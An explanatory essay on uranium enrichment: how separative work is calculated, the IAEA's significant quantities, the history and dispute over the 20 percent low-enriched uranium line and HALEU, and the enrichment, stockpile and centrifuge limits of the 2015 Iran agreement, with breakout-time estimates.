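# Uranium Enrichment Caps and Breakout Time, and Whether AI Has a Comparable Dividing Line

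## Enriched uranium and how the effort of enriching it is measured

Enriched uranium contains a larger share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Most nuclear power reactors need it as fuel. States have built nuclear weapons from two materials, uranium enriched to a much higher level and plutonium, which forms inside reactors. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons, so governments have tried to keep the two uses separate by limiting the share of uranium-235 and how much enriched uranium a state may hold, and by setting a minimum breakout time, which is the time the state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. Judging these limits requires knowing what enrichment does to uranium and why most of the work comes at the beginning.

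### Isotopes and enrichment levels

Isotopes are versions of one element that differ only in the number of neutrons in the nucleus. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons. Uranium-235 nuclei split readily, releasing energy and neutrons that split further nuclei, whereas uranium-238 contributes little to the process directly. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so chemistry is of almost no help in separating them. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* explains that the commercial processes all exploit the 1.27 percent difference in mass. Today's plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which produce one stream richer in uranium-235 than the feed, called the product, and a poorer waste stream, called "tails".

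The enrichment level is the percentage of uranium-235 in the material. A few reactor types, such as Canada's Candu, burn natural uranium. Ordinary light water reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and operators have only begun to go higher. The American reactor Vogtle 2 received test fuel of up to 6 percent in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*. Research reactors, which are used for science and medicine rather than to supply electricity, commonly use fuel of up to 19.75 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent or more.

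Specialists divide this range into low-enriched uranium (LEU), which has less than 20 percent uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which has 20 percent or more. The 20 percent line is a convention, and it explains the figure of 19.75 percent, which keeps research fuel just below the line. The upper part of the LEU range, from 10 to just under 20 percent, is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), although the World Nuclear Association starts HALEU at 5 percent.

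Highly enriched uranium (HEU) has uses other than weapons. Some research reactors use 90 percent uranium to make medical isotopes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), and SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* lists naval reactors as another use. A state that enriches to 60 or 90 percent has some civil explanations to offer, but fewer than one that stops at 5 percent.

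### The separative work unit

The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amounts of material with how far the uranium-235 concentrations of the product and waste differ from that of the feed. Kilograms of product alone are a poor measure because a kilogram of uranium at 90 percent takes far more separation than a kilogram at 5 percent, and a plant can save effort by leaving more uranium-235 in its waste.

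The calculation begins with a mass balance. Let F, P and W be the kilograms of feed, product and waste, and f, p and w the share of uranium-235 in each. Neither uranium in general nor uranium-235 in particular disappears on the way through the plant, so

F = P + W

F·f = P·p + W·w

and the feed for a given amount of product is F = P·(p − w)/(f − w). The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

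where V is the "value function":

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The function is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Its value is 5.771 for waste at 0.3 percent, 4.869 for natural uranium, and 3.028 for uranium at 3.67 percent. The waste has the highest value of the three because it is nearly pure uranium-238, which is also a product of sorting. Separative work is the value of the two streams that leave the plant minus the value of the stream that enters it.

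The physicist Paul Dirac introduced the measure in an unpublished 1941 paper, and Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls developed it the following year. *SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein 2009) retraces their derivation. Fuchs and Peierls took the change in entropy, a measure of disorder, that a small separation produces in a mixture with concentration c, and divided it by c(1 − c), the proportion of possible molecule pairs whose two members differ. They then chose V so that its second derivative is 1/(c(1 − c))². They divided by c(1 − c) because they reasoned that work spent telling apart two identical molecules is wasted. Bernstein is not convinced, since a centrifuge acts on single molecules rather than pairs, but he admits that he has no better reason to offer.

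His puzzle matters little for policy, because the unit still works for accounting. If the final waste is the same, enriching uranium to 90 percent takes the same total SWU whether a plant does it in one run or stops at 5 and 20 percent on the way. The SWU measures separation, not energy, so it represents the same amount of separation in any type of plant. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, the older gaseous diffusion plants used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, and modern centrifuge plants use about 50. A plant's capacity is measured in SWU per year, so dividing the SWU a task requires by that capacity gives the time it will take.

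### What 25 kilograms of uranium-235 costs

The following example uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount international inspectors use for planning when the material is HEU. The feed is natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and the waste is 0.3 percent uranium-235.

At 3.67 percent, the level at which the 2015 nuclear agreement capped Iran's enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 sit in 681 kilograms of uranium. The mass balance gives 5,585 kilograms of feed and 4,904 of waste. The separative work is 681 × 3.028 + 4,904 × 5.771 − 5,585 × 4.869, or a little under 3,200 SWU. The same steps for higher levels give these results:

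| Enrichment level | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Natural uranium needed | Separative work from natural uranium | Share of the work for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 681 kg | 5,590 kg | 3,200 SWU | 59% |
| 5% | 500 kg | 5,720 kg | 3,600 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 5,990 kg | 4,800 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 6,050 kg | 5,200 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 6,060 kg | 5,400 SWU | 100% |

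The enrichment percentage understates how much of the work of reaching weapons grade has been done. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes more than half of that work, and enriching it to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths.

The second column shows why. Enriching uranium means removing uranium-238, and most of it is removed in the first stage. By 3.67 percent the plant has set aside nearly nine-tenths of its starting material, so the later stages process only a small remainder. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, illustrates this with 1,000 coins, of which 7 stand for uranium-235 and 993 for uranium-238. Removing 860 of the uranium-238 coins brings the mixture to 5 percent uranium-235. Removing another 105 brings it to 20 percent, and removing 27 more leaves one uranium-238 coin beside the 7, which is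 close to weapons grade.

Counting coins correctly shows that the first step takes the most effort, but it overstates how much. That step accounts for 87 percent of the coins removed, while NTI puts its share of the effort at 70 percent, with 20 percent for the second step and 10 percent for the last. By those figures, removing a coin in the last step takes between four and five times as much effort as removing one in the first. The last step still takes the least effort overall because very few coins are left to remove.

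These shares depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. If the waste in the example contains 0.2 percent instead of 0.3, enriching to 90 percent takes about 6,300 SWU instead of 5,400, but the natural uranium needed falls from 6,060 kilograms to about 4,880. The share of the work complete at 3.67 percent rises from 59 to 63 percent, and at 20 percent from 89 to 91. Commercial plants also trade extra work for less natural uranium. The World Nuclear Association calculates that one kilogram of 5 percent fuel takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium with waste at 0.25 percent, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kilograms with waste at 0.20 percent.

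Published shares of the work can therefore differ without any of them being wrong. The World Nuclear Association states that about 85 percent of the work of making HALEU is already present in feed at 4.95 percent, while the table above implies about 75 percent for enriching to 20 percent. The formula gives roughly 84 percent if the second plant, which starts from the 4.95 percent material, discards its waste at about the level of natural uranium instead of stripping it down to 0.3 percent. These percentages are meaningful only alongside their waste assumptions, which short fact sheets tend to leave out. Under any reasonable assumption, most of the work comes before 5 percent and only about a tenth of it after 20 percent.

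A second comparison makes it at least as hard to separate civil from military enrichment. Reactors need uranium of low enrichment, but in large amounts. Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, put the yearly fuel of a 1,300-megawatt reactor at 25 tonnes of 3.75 percent uranium, which takes 120,000 SWU to produce. For weapons-grade uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 they give 5,000 SWU, a rounder figure than the table's 5,400. By either figure, a plant just large enough to fuel that reactor could produce more than twenty such quantities a year. A plant that could produce only one or two a year would be far too small to keep the reactor running. A plant's size is therefore no evidence of a military purpose, and a limit on the enrichment level does not limit the plant's capacity.

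### The significant quantity

The 25-kilogram figure in the example comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that inspects civil nuclear programmes. Its safeguards are technical measures, such as material accounts, inspections, seals and environmental samples, for checking that states keep their commitments on the peaceful use of nuclear material. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, though they cover only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

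The model agreement for most other states, as quoted in NTI's *IAEA Safeguards*, sets the objective as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Inspectors need specific amounts to plan their visits, so the IAEA sets them. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The values are 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in LEU, and 8 kilograms of plutonium.

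For uranium the figures count only the uranium-235, so the weight of the whole material is larger: 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20 percent. The figures also jump at 20 percent. A store of 125 kilograms at just under 20 percent counts as a third of a significant quantity, and the same store at exactly 20 percent counts as a whole one, although almost the same enrichment work remains for both. The agency uses two values because HEU is "direct use" material, which needs no further enrichment before it can go into an explosive device, and LEU is not. Safeguards agreements also contain a smoother measure, the effective kilogram, which for enriched uranium is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. On that scale 25 kilograms of uranium-235 count as 0.9 at 3.67 percent, 5 at 20 percent and 22.5 at 90 percent, with no jump at 20 percent. The effective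 kilogram helps determine which sites count as facilities under an agreement.

The IAEA uses the significant quantity to set how sensitive its inspections must be. At a given facility, inspectors aim to do enough to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period. How often they inspect also depends on conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a material into metal weapon components. Conversion time is one to three weeks for most unirradiated HEU compounds and three to twelve months for LEU. The significant quantity allows for processing losses, and the IAEA states that it should not be confused with a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction.

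People still equate a significant quantity with one weapon's worth of material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, for example, describes 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as "sufficient for a nuclear weapon". The IAEA's figure counts uranium-235 rather than total uranium, and marks only the amount at which inspectors cannot exclude the possibility of a weapon. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to this reading and to the equally common one that treats the figure as the minimum for a device. His first objection is strict, since the IAEA's own definition begins with "approximate amount". The second mistake is more dangerous because it suggests that a state with less than a significant quantity cannot have enough for a weapon.

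The United States government does not make that assumption. Its Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. Moore attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, he estimates, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for the extra visits by an agency that is by many accounts chronically short of money. Proposals to change the value therefore become political. Moore does not call for a cut, but he argues that if a state could divert enough for a weapon while staying under the current values, there is an arguable "hole" in the system, which governments ought to acknowledge and keep under review.

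The dispute affects estimates of breakout time. Heinonen and Henderson treat Iran's breakout as complete at 25 kilograms, and a lower threshold would shorten the estimate even if Iran's centrifuges stayed the same.

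## The 20 percent line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium

The IAEA's significant quantity for uranium changes at 20 percent enrichment, a line that is older than the agency. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces it to an American export decision of 1954. The official who proposed the line had also proposed limiting the amount each country could hold, but later governments forgot that limit.

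### An export rule for research reactors

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers should contribute some of their material to peaceful uses through an international agency. Brown and Glaser find several motives for this policy, which became known as Atoms for Peace. It was partly propaganda, but Eisenhower also believed that the United States could spare enriched uranium more easily than the Soviet Union could. American companies stood to gain too, because countries that bought research reactors from them might later buy power reactors. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that spreading power reactors would increase the material available for weapons.

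In August 1954 the National Security Council, which advises the president on security policy, recommended supplying fuel for research reactors abroad, provided it was "of less than weapons grade". No official had yet decided what that meant. The job of defining it went to Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran both the American weapons programme and civil nuclear research. His secret memorandum, since declassified, is titled *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*.

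Hafstad started from an estimate that uranium enriched to less than about 5 percent could not support a nuclear explosion in any amount. Information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos indicated that uranium at 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon, though Hafstad added that no definite limit could be set. He recommended treating uranium up to 10 percent as safe in any quantity and capping each country's total holding of uranium between 10 and 20 percent. He based the cap on a rough formula for the least material that might, in theory, produce a one-kiloton explosion, which is small for a nuclear weapon. The formula gave about 100 kilograms of uranium at 10 percent enrichment and 31 kilograms at 20 percent. He thought that making a weapon would take "the utmost ingenuity" even with the full amount.

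On the weapons evidence alone, 10 percent was the safer limit, but Hafstad chose 20 percent because of the effect on reactors. Advanced American research reactors ran on 93 percent uranium, and a similar reactor using 20 percent fuel would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 and a modest increase in power to perform as well. Below 20 percent, the fuel requirement rose sharply in most designs. At 10 percent, it might be two or three times the requirement at 93 percent, and raising the reactor's power to match would add significantly to the cost. The sharp change Hafstad found near 20 percent was therefore in reactor economics, and he relied on the mass limit to cover the risk of going above 10 percent.

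Hafstad stated the condition in full in the memorandum's recommendations but left it out of the summary, where he referred only to a determination that uranium of 20 percent or less is not of weapons quality. Someone who read only the summary would have come away with the rule that governments use today.

### How the mass limit disappeared

Hafstad expected most customers to want very small reactors or experimental assemblies, and he thought the AEC could supply most of the material at 10 percent or less if it had to. He asked for a first allocation of 100 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for between three and fifty facilities. The cap came to about 6 kilograms of uranium-235 per country at 20 percent enrichment, so the AEC would have had to spread the 100 kilograms over about sixteen countries.

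Customers wanted larger reactors, and American vendors sold several modelled on the Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho. Buyers soon preferred fuel enriched to 20 percent, the highest level on offer. A typical 5-megawatt reactor of this type held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium in its core. One such reactor brought a country close to the 31-kilogram cap, and the first refuelling would put it over because the spent fuel stayed on site. Countries building several research facilities, such as Germany and Japan, would have passed the cap sooner.

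In 1958 the United States also abandoned the 20 percent ceiling and began to export weapons-grade fuel. Hafstad's formula would have allowed each country too little of this fuel to run a research reactor in the megawatt range, so the formula no longer made sense. HEU became the standard fuel, and most reactors that had started on LEU switched to it. Brown and Glaser put American exports at almost 2.7 tonnes of HEU in 1967 alone and almost 18 tonnes by 1978. The Soviet Union also exported weapons-grade fuel, since both governments used research reactors to win allies. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of arms-control experts, reports in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) that weapons-grade fuel from the two countries reached about forty states that had no nuclear weapons. The NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American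 agency responsible for the weapons stockpile and non-proliferation.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made proliferation a pressing concern again. In 1978 the United States set up a programme to develop LEU fuels that could replace HEU in research reactors. The programme brought back the 20 percent ceiling but not the mass limit. In 1980 an international study led by the IAEA recommended reducing research fuel to 20 percent or less, calling that level "a fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability". Hafstad had been more cautious, treating enrichment as a sufficient barrier only up to 10 percent and relying above that on a limit on the amount of material.

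The IAEA wrote the stronger claim into its definitions. It classes uranium below 20 percent as "indirect use" material, meaning that nobody can make an explosive device from it without enriching it further or transmuting it into another material such as plutonium. The agency's closest thing to a mass limit is the significant quantity, which for uranium just under 20 percent is 375 kilograms of material, twelve times Hafstad's cap, but a state may hold as many significant quantities as it likes.

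After a study in the mid-1960s, the AEC wrote US domestic security rules that exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to below 20 percent. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted the same threshold in 1979. The reasons remain classified, but Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, suggest two possible ones. The first is that research reactors used so little HALEU that a thief would have had to rob several at once, which regulators thought implausible. The second is that the industry panel that shaped the AEC's view expected reactors to run on plutonium, and the risk from HALEU might have seemed trivial by comparison. The expected shift to plutonium never happened. In 1984 J. Carson Mark, who had led the Los Alamos division that designed nuclear weapons, told Congress that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent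 was usable in weapons.

The 20 percent line has nevertheless given operators of HEU research reactors a useful target, one that most can reach without ruining their experiments. The United States and Russia pushed harder to convert these reactors after the attacks of September 2001 raised fears of nuclear terrorism. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) reports a switch from HEU to HALEU at Kyoto University. Replacing weapons-grade fuel with HALEU reduces the danger, but many designers of new power reactors intend to use HALEU in place of 5 percent fuel, which increases it.

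### The dispute over HALEU in power reactors

Kemp and colleagues published their article in *Science* in June 2024. Among them were Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, and Frank von Hippel, a co-founder of IPFM. They argue that a weapon is practical with uranium above about 12 percent if enough of it is available, that planned reactors will contain enough, and that present rules protect the material too lightly. They recommend a government study and, on the information now available, a limit of 10 to 12 percent for power reactor fuel. If reactors use anything higher, they want large quantities guarded as strictly as HEU. Set beside the earlier rules, the proposal looks like this:

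| Enrichment level | Hafstad's 1954 proposal | IAEA class today | Proposal by Kemp and colleagues for power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Export in any amount | Indirect use | Permit |
| 10% to just under 20% | Export under a mass limit for each country | Indirect use | Stop at 10 to 12%, or guard large quantities like HEU |
| 20% and above | No export | Direct use | Continue to treat as weapons-usable |

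The claim that HALEU is weapons-usable is the hardest to judge from outside. Kemp and colleagues estimate that several hundred to about 1,000 kilograms of 19.75 percent uranium could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima. They relied on open data and a formula from the wartime bomb project, and they acknowledge that designing such a weapon would be a challenge. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter that such approximations have little value and that turning HALEU into a working explosive would be highly complex, and impossible with some types of fuel. It also accused Kemp and colleagues of calling any material weapons-usable if it has a finite critical mass. That is inaccurate, because they say a chain reaction of the relevant kind becomes possible at about 6 percent and place the practical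 limit at about 12 percent. The society's point about fuel types is stronger, because a limit on enrichment alone treats a fuel that is very hard to process the same as one that is easy to process. The evidence that could settle the matter is classified, and the society itself deferred to the NNSA on it.

Nobody in the exchange disputes that the new reactors would use far more HALEU than research reactors do. Kemp and colleagues count more than ten reactor concepts funded by the American government whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms. In 2018 the industry's lobbying organisation asked the government to make more than 100 tonnes a year available by late in the decade, and Congress has since appropriated over $3 billion for supply. Lyman told Maize, in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* (2025), that the fuel for two leading designs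 would be enriched to an average of 18.5 percent (Natrium, from Bill Gates's company TerraPower) and to 19.75 percent (Oklo's Aurora microreactor).

The American Nuclear Society's main evidence that existing controls are adequate is that research reactors have used HALEU for more than sixty years with no sign of attempted diversion. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel replied in *Science* in January 2025 that the standards were set when HALEU existed only in small quantities. This point seems right, because a good record with kilograms is weak evidence that the controls would work for tonnes, especially if the record is partly due to few sites having had enough to be worth stealing, as it may be.

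Theft and diversion by a government also require different remedies. The strictest security class that applies to HALEU, Category II, is designed to detect theft early, while Category I, which covers comparable amounts of HEU, is designed to prevent it. Moving HALEU into Category I would help against thieves but do little against a government that owns the fuel and employs the guards. Kemp and colleagues warn that if HALEU became a standard fuel without restrictions, countries could be "only days away from a bomb". The American Nuclear Society called this inflammatory and unsupported. That criticism is partly fair, because their article gives no timetable and the IAEA's conversion time is weeks even for most HEU compounds.

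Kemp and colleagues also expect that under a lower limit many designs would go ahead at 10 to 12 percent with "only modest economic consequences", though they grant that some microreactors need HALEU to start. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, object that the article almost completely dismisses a real loss to nuclear technology. They want a limit that permits useful applications while keeping the proliferation risk acceptable. Kemp and colleagues describe their limit as a reasonable balance of risks and benefits, so both sides choose the number by weighing the two, as Hafstad did in choosing 20 percent, but they disagree about how much weight to give each.

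Who may move the line is also disputed. The American Nuclear Society argued that the international community set the definitions through the IAEA and that a unilateral American change would damage cooperation. The reply was that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, and that the United States has usually done the early studies on which international standards rest. The history supports the reply, since both the number and the forgotten mass limit came from the AEC. But many states now share rules that use the number, and an American limit would not bind a foreign supplier of 19.75 percent fuel. The society also complained that the proposal called for a study while announcing its result. The complaint has some basis, since the proposal said that a "key outcome" should be a lower limit.

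### What became of the official study

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, had already asked the NNSA to assess the proliferation and security risks of HALEU in *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2023), and had called for an international effort alongside it. The NNSA's administrator, Jill Hruby, responded to the request in a letter to *Science* on 2 January 2025. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025), she wrote that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the Academies. She named reactor type, enrichment level, quantity and fuel form as the factors that matter, but the 20 percent line accounts only for enrichment level.

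Hruby left office with the Biden administration that month. IPFM still expected the study to go forward, but it seems to have stalled. *Trump's "wins" on nuclear power are losses for taxpayers and public safety*, a commentary circulated by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, noted that the study was absent from the Trump administration's list of nuclear achievements. By October 2026 there was no sign of a published report or a formal cancellation.

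Lyman returned to the subject in November 2025 with an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about a nearly fifty-year-old cable that the government had recently declassified. The extract in Salisbury CND's *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk* (2025) presents the cable as a missing piece in the "murky origins" of IAEA safeguards and as support for concern about HALEU in small reactors. According to the summary by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Lyman sees an urgent need for an international review. His request partly answers the American Nuclear Society's complaint about unilateral action. The cable can show that officials had doubts when they wrote the rules, but weapons specialists still have to judge whether those doubts were correct.

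Meanwhile, the American government has continued to promote the fuel. NNSA's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (2026) announced a delivery from Japan as both a fuel supply for new reactors and a "huge nonproliferation win". The agency also addressed the risk in *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from its non-proliferation office, which promised to help American companies reduce the potential for producing and diverting weapons-usable material. This help is advice to designers and does not change the 20 percent line.

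### What kind of boundary 20 percent is

Some boundaries are physical, meaning that a material's behaviour changes there. Uranium enriched to less than about 5 or 6 percent, depending on the estimate, cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Other boundaries are arbitrary, meaning that a quite different choice would have worked as well. For example, countries need a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but they could choose either side.

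The 20 percent line, like one at 12 percent, is a conventional boundary with a physical basis. Above the minimum enrichment at which a weapon is physically possible, the amount of uranium needed for one falls steadily as enrichment rises, with no sudden change at 20 percent. The total drop is large, however, so the choice of number matters. A line at 3 percent would forbid most ordinary reactor fuel, and a line at 60 percent would allow material that every party to the dispute regards as usable in weapons. Physics narrows the sensible choices to a range, and people pick a number within it by weighing the risk against the uses they want to keep.

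Fuel at 19.75 percent is the hard case for any such line. Bringing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 from natural uranium to 19.75 percent takes about 4,780 SWU by the formula for separative work, and going on to 20 percent takes about 7 more. Hafstad's mass limits for the two levels differ by less than a kilogram. Under the rules, however, reaching 20 percent turns indirect-use material into direct-use material, cuts the significant quantity to a third, and can move a large store from Category II to Category I. The line keeps fuel out of the HEU class, but more uranium-235 makes almost every design problem easier, so most reactor designers choose the highest level that still counts as low-enriched, as the buyers of the 1950s did.

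This alone is not a reason to prefer 12 percent. Any threshold on a smooth scale separates nearly identical materials, and a limit at 12 would soon lead to designs at 11.9. The case for lowering the line has to rest on the whole range between 12 and 20 percent, and on how much material power reactors would bring into it. The 20 percent line works well enough for a few kilograms in a research reactor, but it is less adequate for several tonnes because it leaves out the quantity, which Hafstad thought he needed to know as well as the enrichment level.

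Kemp and colleagues' fallback, which would apply Category I protection to "security-relevant quantities" of HALEU, would make the rule depend on quantity again. It is gentler than Hafstad's measure because it would set how well a country must guard the fuel, not how much it may have. A mass limit would be much harder to revive. Hafstad's failed within a few years because customers wanted 5-megawatt reactors, and the core of one modern power reactor could hold more than ten times what he would have allowed an entire country.

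## The limits in the 2015 Iran agreement: 3.67 percent, 300 kilograms, 5,060 centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the enrichment level and amount of uranium, as Hafstad had proposed for exports in 1954, and also the number and type of centrifuges. Iran concluded the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on 14 July 2015, accepting restrictions for fixed periods in return for relief from sanctions. Six days later, the UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which ruled out treating the agreement's terms as a precedent for other states. The 3.67 percent cap therefore applied only to Iran, unlike the 20 percent line.

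### The terms

The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) publishes the nuclear terms as *Annex I*. Most of the periods it sets start on Implementation Day, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out its first commitments. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) dates this to 16 January 2016.

| Subject | Limit | Duration | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years | January 2031 |
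| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 of the first-generation IR-1 type, in no more than 30 cascades (linked groups of machines) | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years | January 2031 |

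The 300-kilogram limit is measured in uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. About two-thirds of the gas's weight is uranium, so the limit equals 202.8 kilograms of uranium. News reports use both figures, which can mislead readers about the size of a violation. In November 2019 the IAEA reported a stock of 372.3 kilograms, counting only the uranium. That was 84 percent over the limit, but comparing it with the 300-kilogram figure would wrongly give 24 percent.

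Iran could keep testing small numbers of more advanced centrifuges, but it could not accumulate enriched uranium from the tests. When it tested its newest models, it had to mix the enriched and depleted streams back together. It also moved about 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 more advanced ones from Natanz into IAEA-monitored storage.

### Removing one limit at a time

The permitted centrifuges could produce the permitted stock in about ten weeks. Richard Nephew, who had worked on the American side of the negotiations, wrote Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* shortly before the agreement. He assumed that an IR-1 does about one SWU a year. At that rate, 5,060 machines do about 5,000 SWU a year, and producing 203 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent takes about 950. Once the stock reached the limit, Iran had to dilute or sell whatever else it produced.

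Without the 3.67 percent cap, Iran could have enriched uranium further while staying within the limits on centrifuges and stockpile weight. A significant quantity at 60 percent weighs only 42 kilograms, well below the 203 kilograms allowed, and takes about 5,200 SWU to produce from natural uranium, or roughly a year's work for the plant. That material would have needed very little further work to reach weapons grade.

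Without the 300-kilogram limit, the plant could keep enriching uranium to 3.67 percent and stockpiling it. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The State Of The Deal* (2019), Nephew estimated that with 1,200 kilograms at 3.67 percent and 5,000 centrifuges, Iran would be five to six months from enough material for a weapon, perhaps less. The agreement aimed for a year. A larger stockpile shortens the time because the work of enriching that uranium to 3.67 percent is already done.

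Extra uranium can also substitute for centrifuges, because an operator with more feed can leave more uranium-235 in the waste. *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 blog post of deliberately crude calculations, estimates that about 1,000 kilograms at 3.67 percent yield 25 kilograms at 90 percent with about 1,000 SWU if the waste still contains 1.5 percent uranium-235. With two-thirds as much feed, the operator would have to lower the waste's uranium-235 content to 0.3 percent, and the same product would take about 1,700 SWU.

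A limit on machines has to specify the type as well as the number. *Coming Up Short* estimates that the more advanced IR-6 does about 6 SWU a year, and Iranian officials have claimed that it enriches ten times as fast as the IR-1. By the lower estimate, 5,060 IR-6 machines would do about 30,000 SWU a year. The post also compares two breakouts that start with the same 300 kilograms at 3.67 percent and 5,000 IR-1 machines. If Iran adds more IR-1s at a modest pace, the breakout takes close to a year. If it adds IR-6s at the pace it reached in 2025, the breakout takes four to five months.

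The agreement removed the limit on centrifuges first, after ten years. In October 2015, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called for a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years. Chin and Lincy calculate that this capacity, if used for weapons, would be enough for almost 50 a year, assuming 4,000 SWU per weapon. At 5,400 SWU per weapon, it would be enough for about 35. Either way, breakout time under the remaining caps on stockpile and enrichment level would have been much shorter in their last five years than in their first ten, even if Iran had fully complied with them.

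### Where the numbers came from

Uranium's behaviour does not change at 3.67 percent enrichment. Nephew called it "a convenient figure" in 2019, because power reactors typically use fuel at about that level, and said that the exact number mattered less than keeping enrichment low. Annex I also sets 3.67 percent as the maximum for fuel in the research reactor at Arak, which Iran agreed to rebuild. A cap of 5 percent would also have suited ordinary reactors, but it would have let Iran store more enrichment work in each kilogram of uranium.

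The negotiators chose the other two numbers together to meet an American target, which was that Iran should need at least a year to produce material for one weapon. By Nephew's account, Iran had about 20,000 centrifuges installed and about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The agreement let it operate about a quarter as many centrifuges and keep 3 percent of the uranium. Other pairs of numbers would have met the same target, since a smaller stock leaves room for more machines. The uneven figure of 5,060 seems to reflect the machines already in place at Natanz, because Annex I let Iran keep up to 30 cascades "in their current configurations".

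The target also explains the dispute over the centrifuges in storage. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas objected in the *New York Times* that in a breakout Iran would obviously use its spares, some 14,000 by his count. Nephew agreed, but replied that installing them takes time and that inspectors would notice, which depends on their having access throughout. Iran had installed about 11,000 in its fastest two years. Nephew also opposed destroying the spares, because Iran would then demand a factory to replace machines that broke, and legal production would make secret production harder to detect.

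### What counted towards the 300 kilograms

Kuperman's second objection was about chemical form. Centrifuges need gas, but Iran had turned part of its stock into uranium oxide, a solid used to make fuel. If the limit covered only gas, Iran could keep tonnes of oxide and convert it back within weeks. Nephew answered that the limit had to cover both, because the 10,000 kilograms Iran had agreed to reduce was more than all the gas it had ever held. He took some of the blame for the confusion, because an earlier American fact sheet, finished at two in the morning, was loosely worded. The final text included the words "or the equivalent in different chemical forms", which settled the point in his favour.

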